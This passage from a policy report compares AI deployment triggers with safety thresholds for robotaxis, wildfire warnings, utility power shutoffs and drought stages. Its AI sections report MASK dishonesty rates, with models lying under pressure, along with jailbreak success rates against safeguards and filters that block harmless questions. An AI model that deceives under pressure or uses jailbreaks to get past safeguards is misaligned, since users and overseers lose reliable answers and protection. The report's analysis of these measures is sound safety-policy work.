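A trial like this measures something much closer to the harm than a set of questions does, but it is too slow to trigger restrictions. Two new models came out while the participants were still working, and the results appeared almost eight months after the first session. By August 2026, companies had moved from the trial's Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Trials are more useful for calibrating quicker tests. A company could repeat one every year or so to learn how much real help a given test score tends to represent, and rely on the quick tests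 in between.

### Safeguards and xAI's two limits

The usual way to measure a safeguard is to count how often a model provides help that it should refuse. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, made such a count a public condition for release in its *Risk Management Framework* (August 20, 2025). A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to give dishonest answers to fewer than 1 in 2 questions on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. The first limit is a control indicator. The second measures a tendency that xAI treated as a sign that people might lose control of a model.

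xAI dropped both limits when it replaced its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30. Under the new version, xAI releases a model if it judges from all the available evidence that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. In August, xAI nevertheless reported that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's thresholds for hazardous knowledge. The framework gives no figures for these thresholds, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

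The MASK limit had little effect even while it was in force. Six days after publishing it, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for Grok Code Fast 1 and released the model anyway. The company explained that the model was for coding and that it did not expect wide use of the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the limit had no exception for particular uses. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, met the limit in one setting and exceeded it in another. Its dishonesty rate was 47 percent when it reasoned before answering and 63 percent when it did not, according to Microsoft's catalog page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. A usable trigger would have to specify which setting counts.

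The blog version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also makes a more basic objection. It argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous damage in pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Lying under pressure could contribute to such a disaster, but xAI gave no evidence that a model at 60 percent is harder to control than one at 40 percent. The company has since switched to a regraded version that does not count obvious role-play as lying, and reports 1.9 percent for Grok 4.6. This version may well be a better measure of dishonesty, but its results cannot be compared with the earlier 71.9 percent or with the old limit.

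The limit on restricted questions is easier to defend, because the safeguard is meant to refuse them. But someone who wants help with a weapon can ask more than once. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 14 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a company may block the account after the third one, or an attacker may find a method that works every time.

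The result also depends on which attacks the company tries. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the success rate of xAI's standard set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, fell from 0.73 to 0.04 percent, but the success rate of another set, StrongREJECT, rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent. Neither set covers methods that attackers have yet to invent, so a new method can defeat a safeguard soon after it passes its tests, even if the model hasn't changed.

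### Harm per mile

For driverless cars, researchers can calculate the rate of harm directly, as crashes per mile. Waymo's *Safety Impact* web page reports the company's crash data for 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95 percent, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

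The outcome is clearly defined, and the Waymo count comes from crash reports that federal rules require. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. The result still depends on how the human crash rate is calculated. About 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 percent. Waymo also weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, and the reduction would be smaller if Waymo's cars were compared only with sober, attentive ones.

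The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police 68 percent below the human rate. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The two sets of results look different city by city.

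| City | Waymo cars, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, injury crashes per million miles | Reduction in injury crashes (Waymo) | Change in all police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% higher (small sample) |

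San Francisco has the largest reduction of the four cities by one measure, but the smallest by the other if Austin's small sample is excluded. The periods and methods differ, so the comparison is inexact, but a regulator who set a separate trigger for each city could get opposite results depending on which crashes the trigger counted.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, which account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also notes that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers their injury rate. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82 percent less common, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the Waymo car.

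Even this indicator is slow to show a change in risk. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, so the average could hide a bad update. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, the company would expect 1.3 of them after a million miles instead of 0.7, a difference too small to detect. After 20 million miles, it would expect 27 instead of 13, which would usually be noticeable. Serious injuries occur at a rate of about 0.01 per million miles, so doubling that rate would produce only about 10 crashes instead of 5 over 500 million miles. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because its cars have not driven enough miles to make one statistically meaningful.

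A rate per mile also doesn't account for how many miles are driven. If use grows tenfold and the rate stays the same, ten times as many people get hurt, but a trigger based on the rate doesn't fire. A regulator who wants to limit total harm has to track both the rate and the miles driven.

Language models have no obvious unit of use comparable to a mile driven. A question about a recipe and a week of autonomous programming could each count as one use, though the second has far more potential for damage. Harm is also hard to count, because an AI company may see a conversation without learning what the user did afterward, whereas a car company knows when its car hits something. xAI observed in its 2025 framework that private use limits how much outsiders can report.

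### Harms too rare to count

An indicator of catastrophic risk can be impossible to check even when the catastrophe is well defined. California's law on advanced AI covers incidents in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert-level help with a weapon. Such events would be easy to recognize, but a rule that works would prevent nearly all of them, leaving almost no events to compare the indicator with.

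Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that deployment restrictions had kept risk within the limit. Suppose society tolerates a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe per year, and the actual chance is 5 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would still be 60 percent, compared with 90 percent if the annual chance were 1 percent. The models would also have changed many times in those ten years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, notes that some of the harms could be irreversible, which leaves little opportunity to learn from mistakes.

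The alternative is to divide a path to catastrophe into steps and check as many of them as possible. Campos and colleagues recommend this, and Hong and colleagues in effect tested a few of the steps in harmless form. It is probably the best method available, but small errors in the estimates multiply. If a scenario has five steps and experts give each a 50 percent chance once the previous one has succeeded, the whole path has a chance of about 3 percent. If the right figure for each step is 60 percent, a difference few experts would notice, the total is about 8 percent, more than double the first estimate.

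### Triggers that wait for an incident

A simpler rule would tighten restrictions after a certain number of harmful incidents. It wouldn't depend on whether a test score predicts harm, because it counts harm that has already happened, but this also means it would respond late. After someone misuses a model, it takes time for the damage to occur, for the victims to notice, and for investigators to confirm the link to the model.

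In a hypothetical case, a model contributes to one serious fraud a week, investigators need 90 days to confirm each one, and the restriction begins at the third confirmed case. The third fraud happens on day 21 and is confirmed on day 111, after 15 frauds have taken place. If the trigger were three suspected cases, and a suspicion took a week to form, the restriction would begin on day 28, after four frauds, but some suspicions will be wrong. With a single catastrophic attack, even the fastest confirmation comes after all the damage, and no one can take back the copies of an open-weight model.

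An incident trigger can respond earlier if officials impose a provisional restriction when they suspect an incident and lift it when they disprove the suspicion. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for possible security breaches works this way. xAI's 2026 framework also allows action before harm. The company may cut off users when it identifies an incident or an imminent threat, or temporarily shut down the whole system until it has a more targeted response. But xAI has not committed to either step, and it has set no deadline or threshold number of incidents.

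A second approach is to count minor events that tend to come before serious ones, such as blocked attempts to misuse a model. Waymo has to report any physical contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, and in 41 percent of its reported crashes the collision changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. Minor crashes are plentiful, so their rate responds faster than the rate of serious injuries. They may not predict serious crashes, however, and San Francisco's two results are a reason to check. Researchers can do this for cars by comparing minor crashes with injuries, but there are almost no cases of catastrophic AI misuse to compare with the minor events.

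Incident counts also depend on how hard people look. A company that monitors its models closely can find more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its models are safer. The count therefore needs common rules on what to report and a measure of how much the models are used. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, could calculate crash rates for Waymo but not for its competitors, because only Waymo's mileage was available. It also had to classify crashes from written descriptions, a method its abstract calls unsustainable as fleets grow. Regulators who intend to use incidents as a trigger have to set up the reporting well before they need it.

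### Merging indicators into one index

Combining AI risk indicators into one index, as fire agencies do with theirs, might help cover the gaps in each. But the weights would mostly reflect the opinions of the people who chose them, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the observations of real fires that McArthur could use to weight his index.

An average can also hide the most important change. xAI gave Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 the same multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge in three fields.

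| Field | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 90.9% | 90.0% | −0.9 |
| Chemistry | 87.3% | 85.3% | −2.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.2% | 90.1% | +6.9 |
| Simple average | 87.1% | 88.5% | +1.3 |

A trigger that fires when the average rises by 3 points would miss the jump in cybersecurity. The average also doesn't show which safeguard to strengthen. Filters for questions about pathogens don't stop cyberattacks, and a company that knows only that its index rose by 1.3 points can't tell whether to improve those filters or its protections against cyberattacks.

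One alternative is to keep the indicators separate and let the worst one determine the stage. This preserves the warning from each field but produces more false alarms. If five independent indicators each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. Officials can make false alarms less disruptive by restricting only the field where the alarm occurred, for instance by limiting access to a model's hacking abilities but not to its biology answers.

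The riskiest measures to combine into one index are those of danger and protection. If a company subtracts a safeguard score from a capability score, a very capable model with strong filters could get the same value as a weak model with none. But someone who steals the weights of both can remove the first model's filters, leaving it far more dangerous than the second. Campos and colleagues keep this difference visible by using separate thresholds.

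## False alarms, missed alarms and where to set the trigger

Officials who have chosen an indicator still have to decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid a missed alarm. *Verification of Red Flag Warnings across the Northwestern U.S.* (Clark, Abatzoglou and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from August 10, 2015, when the US National Weather Service warned of dangerous fire weather in 32 zones of the Northwest. A new large fire started that day or the next in 11 of the zones, and none in the other 21. There were also 11 cases of a large fire in a zone without a warning. Forecasters could have caught some of those by warning more zones, but that would have meant more false alarms.

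### The cost-loss rule

A simple formula balances the two errors. Suppose a restriction costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of L if it is. When the probability of danger is p, the restriction prevents an average loss of p × L, so it is worth imposing if p × L is more than C. Dividing both by L gives the rule:

restrict when p > C / L

If a day's fire ban costs campers and local businesses $10,000 and would prevent a $1 million fire, officials should impose it whenever the chance of such a fire is above 1 percent. Most of these bans will prove unnecessary, even if the forecasts are excellent. When the chance is just above 1 percent, about 99 bans in 100 will be unnecessary, so a large share of false alarms doesn't prove that the trigger is too low.

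The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose 1 model in 50 is dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, about 16 percent, are dangerous.

If releasing a dangerous model causes a loss 20 times the cost of restricting one, the rule is to restrict any model with more than a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, so developers should restrict all 116. Counting the cost of one restriction as 1, this costs 116 and prevents losses of 360. Only two of the other 884 models, or about 0.2 percent, are dangerous, so restricting those as well would cost another 884 and prevent losses of only 40.

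Developers could also lower the test's trigger. Suppose the lower trigger catches 19 of the 20 dangerous models but also flags 196 safe ones. It flags 99 models that the higher trigger does not, of which 98 are safe and one is dangerous. Lowering the trigger is therefore worthwhile only if the loss is more than 99 times the cost of a restriction. The table adds up restrictions and losses for 1,000 models, with the cost of one restriction as the unit.

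| Policy | Total cost if the loss is 20 | If the loss is 200 | If the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict no models | 400 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Restrict models above the original trigger | **156** | 516 | 2,116 |
| Restrict models above the lower trigger | 235 | **415** | 1,215 |
| Restrict every model | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** |

The original trigger keeps total losses lowest if the loss is 20, and the lower trigger does if the loss is 200. If the loss is 1,000, developers should restrict everything, whatever the test result.

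### When nobody agrees on the loss

Estimates of the loss from a catastrophe can differ by much more than the factor of 50 in the table. Someone who thinks a model could help cause a pandemic might put the loss at a million times the cost of a restriction, and would then restrict the model at a probability of one in a million. No current test can show that the probability is lower than that. Someone who expects a few more frauds at worst would release nearly everything. The rule can't settle their dispute, but they can use it to see that they disagree about the loss and could still agree about the test.

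The probability is uncertain too. The figure of 1 in 50 is invented, and AI developers have no equivalent of the fire records to replace it. If only 1 model in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 1 percent of the flagged models would be, and with a loss of 20, developers should then release every flagged model.

L is only the loss that the restriction prevents. If the restriction prevents half the loss, the probability needed to justify it doubles, from 5 to 10 percent in the example.

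The rule also doesn't account for who bears the losses. A company that holds back a model loses revenue, while strangers would suffer most of the damage from a catastrophe, so a company that considers only its own interests will set its trigger too high. A power company that shuts off electricity to prevent fires is tempted to set its trigger too low, because its customers bear much of the harm from an outage. When PG&E, the main utility in northern California, shut off power in October 2019, Utility Dive reported that city and county governments complained of a "self-imposed emergency."

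### How well Red Flag Warnings match large fires

The warnings of August 2015 were Red Flag Warnings, which the Weather Service issues up to 48 hours ahead when it expects weather that could start many fires or spread them quickly. The warnings don't restrict anyone by themselves, but fire agencies use them to plan staffing, and PG&E considers them before it cuts power.

Clark and colleagues compared 8,940 warning days from 2006 to 2015 with the days on which large new fires started, counting each zone separately. They defined a large fire as one in the largest 10 percent for its zone. Warnings were in effect on 29 percent of the days when such a fire started. Warnings on random dates at the same time of year would have covered about 13 percent, so the forecasters had skill but still missed most of the days. The totals also imply that roughly four warning days in five brought no new large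 fire. This makes the warnings look somewhat worse than they were, because the researchers counted those days as false alarms even when an existing fire grew rapidly.

The warnings caught 46 percent of days with a large fire caused by lightning but only 17 percent of days with a large fire caused by people. Forecasters often issue a warning because they expect lightning with little rain, but none of their criteria predict where people will be careless. The warnings caught 42 percent of large-fire days when the vegetation was unusually dry, compared with 23 percent at other times.

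*The Efficacy of Red Flag Warnings in Mitigating Human-Caused Wildfires* (Abatzoglou, Fleishman and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 11 western states and to 2020. Warnings were in effect on 2.8 percent of days, and about a fifth of fires of 40 hectares or more started on those days (the paper gives both 19 and 22 percent). Large fires were therefore about seven times as common on warning days as they would have been if spread evenly over the year. The region's four deadliest wildfires all occurred during warnings. Counting all large fires equally misses this, and under the cost-loss rule a trigger that catches the worst fires can be worth having even if it misses most of the others.

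Local Weather Service offices choose their own criteria for these warnings. Jakober, Brown and Wall (2023), in *Development of a Decision Matrix for National Weather Service Red Flag Warnings*, cite an earlier count of at least 524 different criteria in 40 regional plans. They propose scoring humidity, wind and the Energy Release Component from 1 to 5 by local percentile and considering a warning when the total reaches 11. Of 684 fires that spread exceptionally fast, 68 percent reached that score. But the researchers did little work on how often days without such fires also reach it, so the number of false alarms is unknown. This is a serious gap because some fire agencies were already worried about too many warnings.

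### Warnings that prevent the fires they predict

A warning that prevents a fire can look like a false alarm. If people see it and put off burning their yard waste, no fire starts, and the records show a warning without a fire. Clark and colleagues suspected that this lowered the warnings' score. Warnings can't stop lightning from starting fires, so prevention may explain part of the gap between 46 and 17 percent.

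To measure the effect of a warning directly, researchers would need days with the same weather but no warning, which are rare because the weather is the reason for the warning. Abatzoglou and colleagues used the nearest substitute, days shortly before and after each warning, which had similar long-term dryness and fell in the same season but had milder weather. On warning days without lightning, power lines caused 120 percent more fires than on the comparison days and smoking caused 65 percent more, but burning debris caused only 13 percent more.

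Overall, fires linked to infrastructure or habit rose by 41 percent, while fires from activities that people can postpone, such as campfires and fireworks, rose by 13 percent. One would expect this difference if bad weather made every kind of fire more likely and the warnings persuaded some people to wait. However, wind affects power lines more directly than bonfires, which weakens this evidence. Abatzoglou and colleagues concluded that the warnings had only a limited effect on fire prevention.

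False alarms might also make people ignore later warnings. The cost-loss rule leaves out this effect because it treats each decision separately. Abatzoglou and colleagues suggest this could happen in places with more than 30 warning days a year, but they did not measure it. Their regional results allow a rough check. If the effect were strong, fires that people could have postponed should rise most on warning days in the places with the most warnings, which are western Utah, eastern New Mexico and southeastern Colorado. Of those three states, only Colorado had a statistically significant rise, and the Northwest and southwestern California had one too. These results give little support to the idea that frequent warnings make people ignore them, although the regions differ in many other ways.

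Jakober and colleagues recommend that forecasters say how severe and how uncertain the danger is, which might make false alarms easier to accept. Compulsory restrictions depend less on public trust than warnings do. A power shutoff works even if nobody trusts the forecast. However, a utility that often cuts power for no visible reason may lose permission to do it.

### Power shutoffs in California

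High winds can blow branches into power lines and start fires, so California's utilities sometimes turn the lines off in advance. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) gives the company's current triggers. PG&E considers a shutoff when sustained wind is above 19 mph, relative humidity is below 30 percent, dead wood and living plants are dry enough, and the modeled chance of a fire becoming catastrophic is above 20 percent. It then looks for a further reason to act, such as a high score on an index that combines the chance of a line starting a fire with the chance of that fire becoming catastrophic. Another is a simulated fire that spreads faster than about 0.4 mph with flames longer than 10 feet.

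PG&E also uses a version of the cost-loss rule. For each circuit, a tool divides the potential harm from a wildfire by the harm from an outage, and a ratio above one supports a shutoff. The tool puts deaths, lost power and money on a single scale. It estimates outage deaths from earlier blackouts and gives extra weight to rare but very large losses. PG&E has therefore had to assign values to losses, and people could reasonably dispute those values.

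Unlike the rule's inputs, those PG&E lists for the tool don't include the probability that a line will start a fire, so the ratio appears to compare a certain outage with a possible fire. The company considers that probability only earlier, when it applies its weather triggers. The meteorologist in charge may still recommend a shutoff when the ratio is below one, because the tool simulates only the first eight hours of a fire and can understate the damage.

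On July 15, 2026, PG&E cut power to 5,186 customers in eight counties. The forecast had worsened so quickly that the company missed the 48-to-72-hour notice it was supposed to give public agencies. Waiting for a more accurate forecast leaves people less time to prepare. Gusts reached 55 mph, and crews found no damage when they inspected the lines before restoring power.

The restriction doesn't erase the evidence these inspections provide, because branches fall on power lines whether or not the power is on. The *2019 PSPS Event Wildfire Risk Analysis Report* (2021), which the state regulator commissioned from the fire-modelling company Technosylva, covers the largest shutoff in the table below. The August 2021 figures come from PG&E, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from Filsinger Energy Partners (2025), the state's observer at PG&E.

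| Shutoff | Customers cut off | Cases of damage or hazards | Cases per 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26–29, 2019 | about 941,000 | 441 | 4.7 |
| August 2021 | about 50,000 | at least 4 | at least 0.8 |
| November 5, 2024 | 21,357 | 11 | 5.2 |
| Four shutoffs, December 2024 to January 2025 | 571 to 583 each | 0 | 0 |
| July 15, 2026 | 5,186 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros don't show that the later shutoffs were mistakes. At the November 2024 rate, inspectors would expect to find 0.3 cases in a shutoff of 583 customers and fewer than three in July 2026. Even a large shutoff with no damage could have been the right decision.

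A damaged line doesn't always mean that the shutoff prevented a fire. According to Laezman (2019), PG&E found more than 115 cases of damage after an earlier shutoff in October 2019 but judged that only 56 would probably have caused arcing, in which electricity jumps through the air and can throw sparks. For the later October shutoff, Technosylva simulated a 24-hour fire at each of 422 damaged points inside the shutoff area. Together, the simulated fires reached about 258,000 buildings and burned 3 million acres.

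Those totals far overstate what the shutoff prevented. Technosylva assumed that every case of likely arcing would start a fire and that nobody would fight it, and it moved some ignitions to the hour with the worst weather. It also added up fires that overlapped, so it counted some buildings more than once. PG&E itself decided which damage would have caused arcing, and the regulator did not validate the results.

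The simulations are more useful for comparing places. In 115 of the 422 cases, the simulated fire reached fewer than 100 people, and Technosylva suggested that some of those areas might not be worth cutting off. The outage lasted 55 hours on average and totaled about 52 million customer-hours, but the company did not estimate the harm it caused. Repeated outages add to the harm. In San Diego, SDG&E's *January 7-16, 2025 PSPS Post-Event Report* counts 23,013 customer shutoffs but only 15,103 different customers, so many lost power more than once.

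PG&E's shutoffs have become much smaller since 2019. Filsinger Energy Partners attributes this partly to forecasts on a 0.7-kilometre grid, down from 2 or 3 kilometres. A more precise indicator can reduce both false and missed alarms, which moving the trigger cannot do. PG&E has also made each false alarm less disruptive. In November 2024, measures such as rerouting power and running temporary generators kept power on for 192,894 customers who would otherwise have lost it.

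### AI safeguards switched on as a precaution

An AI developer can set a very low trigger by acting whenever it cannot rule out a danger. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The company had not determined that the model was capable enough to require them, but Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons.

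The protections included classifiers, programs that check questions and answers and block a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers and put more than 100 security controls in place. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the model's weights are a very large file, a thief would need longer to copy them, and staff would have more time to notice. Anthropic expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some blocking of legitimate questions. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

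The most direct public evidence since then is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Opus 4 and found no clear benefit to novices. This gives some reason to think the precaution was a false alarm, but the trial was too small to settle the question, and Anthropic's threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds rather than novices. Anthropic's policy now commits it to keeping the protections at least as robust, so a measure it introduced as provisional has become a standing one.

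OpenAI paused work on Astra as a precaution, and further tests in 2026 confirmed within a month that Astra had Critical hacking ability. If the company had waited for proof, it would have continued the work under weaker security for those weeks.

The strongest argument for precaution is that some safeguards impose little burden. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A filter that imposes a burden of 1 unit and prevents 80 percent of the loss is worth using if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 800. Withholding the model imposes a burden of 100 units and prevents the whole loss, so without a filter it is worthwhile above 10 percent. With the filter on, withholding the model would prevent only the remaining 200 units of loss, so the probability would have to be above 50 percent. A developer can therefore reasonably filter a model on a suspicion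 and still demand much stronger evidence before withholding it. The argument is weaker if someone could steal the weights, since the filter would then prevent less of the loss.

The burden of false alarms falls mainly on people with legitimate questions. Suppose that 10 of a million conversations about biology are attempts to make a weapon, and that a filter stops 9 of them but also blocks 0.5 percent of the rest. It would block about 5,000 harmless conversations, or about 560 for each dangerous one it stops. That is worthwhile if helping one would-be attacker does more harm than blocking that many harmless conversations. It surely does for a weapon that could kill thousands, but it may not for petty crime, which is a good reason to keep such filters narrow. Anthropic's protections target extended help with weapons and aren't meant to block single facts that anyone can look up.

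A more serious objection to a "cannot rule out" trigger is that it depends on the tests as much as on the model. If the tests are poor or the models already get nearly everything right, developers can't rule out danger in any new model, and the trigger stops separating dangerous models from safe ones. A restriction that began this way is also hard to lift, because the developer has to show that the danger is absent, which it could not do at the start. Years without an attack won't show this, since the safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried. Developers need something like PG&E's line inspections, which find damage even while the power is off. The nearest equivalent is to keep testing the model with its filters removed, in a controlled setting and with enough participants to detect a real difference.

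## Drought stages: when restrictions begin and when they end

If a drought plan begins and ends a restriction at the same reservoir level, the restriction can switch on and off repeatedly while the reservoir stays near that level. Utilities can prevent most of this switching, but restrictions then usually start later or last longer.

### Why a single trigger makes restrictions flicker

Suppose officials take a reading every week and change the drought stage whenever it falls on the opposite side of the trigger from the last one. If each reading is equally likely to fall above or below the trigger, regardless of the last one, the stage changes in about half the weeks, or 26 times a year. Customers would have little time to learn each rule before it changed.

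Reservoir levels change slowly because most of the water there this week will still be there next week, but test scores for AI models can vary by chance. A developer who repeats a test on the same model often gets a slightly different score, so a model whose true score is right at the trigger could pass one week and fail the next without having changed.

With hysteresis, stage changes quickly become rarer as the gap between the entry and exit levels widens. For example, the true level might stay constant while weekly readings scatter around it in a bell curve. If the entry level is one standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) below the true level and the exit level is one above it, each reading has a 16 percent chance of changing the stage, or about one week in six. With two standard deviations on each side, the chance is 2.3 percent, or less than once in 40 weeks.

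### Ten-day averages at the Edwards Aquifer

More than two and a half million people in south-central Texas rely on the Edwards Aquifer, a body of underground water. The Edwards Aquifer Authority limits how much permit holders may pump from it. In the pool that supplies San Antonio, it watches the water level in one well, called J-17, and the flow of two springs, San Marcos and Comal. The springs are also home to threatened and endangered species, so their flow measures part of what the limits are meant to protect. The Edwards Aquifer Authority's *EAA Critical Period Management Plan* sets these levels:

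| Stage | J-17 well, feet above sea level | San Marcos Springs, cubic feet per second | Comal Springs, cubic feet per second | Cut in permitted pumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 660 | below 96 | below 225 | 20% |
| 2 | below 650 | below 80 | below 200 | 30% |
| 3 | below 640 | not used | below 150 | 35% |
| 4 | below 630 | not used | below 100 | 40% |
| 5 | below 625 | not used | below 45 (ten-day average) or 40 (three-day average) | 44% |

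The first four rows match a 2009 chart, *Critical Period Triggers, Stages, and Withdrawal Reductions*, so pumpers have had many years to learn them.

The Authority compares ten-day averages with these levels, which smooths out brief ups and downs. If daily readings scattered at random around a trigger, a rule based on single readings would change the stage every two days on average. A rule based on the ten-day average would change it about every seven days, because consecutive averages share nine of their ten readings.

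Averaging also delays the response. If the flow at Comal Springs dropped overnight from 60 to 38 cubic feet per second, the ten-day average would take seven days to fall below 45. This is probably why Stage 5 can also begin when the three-day average falls below 40, which would happen on the third day. To leave Stage 5, the ten-day average has to be 45 or more. Read literally, that requirement would already be met on the day the stage began, because the ten-day average would still be about 53. The Authority would presumably not lift the stage that day, but a rule meant to run without much human judgment should require both averages to recover.

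According to the Edwards Aquifer Authority's *Critical Period/Drought Management (CPM)*, any one of the three indicators can trigger a stricter stage, but all three must be above the levels for the current stage before the Authority relaxes it. Suppose the well is at 655 feet, Comal Springs at 210 and San Marcos Springs at 78. The first two readings fall in Stage 1, but the San Marcos reading puts the whole pool in Stage 2, so pumpers lose 30 percent of their allowance instead of 20.

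This rule is a sensible protection against missed alarms, because one indicator that recovers early cannot end the restriction by itself. But except in Stage 5, it has no hysteresis. "Any one below" and "all above" are exact opposites, so the same three averages lead to the same stage whether the aquifer is falling or rising. If San Marcos Springs hovered around 80, the stage would also go back and forth, though averaging would slow the changes.

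San Antonio's city utility, SAWS, sets its own drought stages for its customers, and in 2026 it left Stage 3 twice in less than four months. By late July all the indicators were above the Authority's Stage 2 levels for the first time since April 2022, and J-17 stood at 651.7 feet (Pope and Barraza, 2026, *Will SAWS reduce current water restrictions?*). The Authority had already eased its pumping limits to Stage 1, but SAWS had kept its customers in Stage 3 since June 2024. SAWS moved them to Stage 2 on August 4, although their watering days and times did not change (Dague, Heath and Spivey, 2026, *SAWS customers to enter Stage 2 water restrictions*). It must have returned to Stage 3 after that, because on November 20 Clayton (2026), in *SAWS ends Stage 3 water restrictions*, reported that it was leaving Stage 3 again, now that the aquifer's ten-day average had passed 640 feet.

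If the well level was the reason, random scatter is an unlikely explanation, because the water would have had to fall by about 12 feet and then rise again. A rule that responds to a real change is working as intended. An exit level of 650 feet would not have prevented the first exit, since the well was already above that. It would have prevented the second, but Stage 3 would have lasted longer.

### Separate exit levels in Corpus Christi

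Corpus Christi, on the Texas coast, starts and ends its drought restrictions at different reservoir levels. The city's *Drought Contingency Plan* (2025), adopted that March, uses one indicator, the combined storage of two reservoirs as a percentage of their capacity.

| Stage | Begins when storage falls below | Can end when storage rises above | Target cut in demand | Lawn sprinklers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
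| Watch | 50% | 50% for 15 days in a row | 5% | once a week (voluntary) |
| Stage 1 | 40% | 50% | 5% | once a week |
| Stage 2 | 30% | 40% | 10% | once every two weeks |
| Stage 3 | 20% | 30% | 15% | banned |

Each compulsory stage has a gap of 10 percentage points. Above Stage 3 there is also a water emergency, which depends on projected supply and demand.

The city went through most of this table between 2024 and 2026. Storage fell to 19.9 percent in December 2024, according to Texas Public Radio's *You can't wash your boat at home in Corpus Christi* (2024), and Stage 3 began on December 16. Storage kept falling, to a record low of 7.7 percent in May 2026, before heavy rain came. City Manager Peter Zanoni ended Stage 3 on August 4, after 596 days, according to KRIS 6 News' *Corpus Christi ends 18-month Stage 3 water restrictions*. He announced Stage 1 on August 25, and it took effect two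 days later, according to Bishop (2026) in *Corpus Christi moving to Stage 1 water restrictions on Thursday*. The city was still in Stage 1 on November 30, when Benitez (2026) reported the latest figure in *Local water supply hits 40.2% capacity*. The last column below applies the same entry levels without any gap.

| Date | Storage | Actual stage | Stage with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 19.9% | Stage 3 | Stage 3 |
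| May 2026 | 7.7% | Stage 3 | Stage 3 |
| August 4, 2026 | 36.9% | Stage 2 | Stage 1 |
| August 27, 2026 | about 42% (two days earlier) | Stage 1 | Watch |
| November 30, 2026 | 40.2% | Stage 1 | Watch |

The November reading of 40.2 percent shows most clearly why the gap is useful. Without the gap, the city would have no compulsory limits at that level, but a drop of only 0.3 points would bring them back. With the gap, storage has to rise almost 10 points before Stage 1 can end, and fall more than 10 before Stage 2 returns.

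The gap does not prevent a quick series of changes in one direction. Stage 2 lasted only 23 days because the reservoirs quickly filled past the next exit level. On August 4, when storage was expected to pass 40 percent briefly, Zanoni had said the city would stay in Stage 2 because "it wouldn't be worth going to Stage 1 for two weeks" and the change would confuse people. He could do so because the plan permits, but does not require, him to end a stage at the exit level. Three weeks later he moved the city to Stage 1 after all, and that stage has lasted at least three months.

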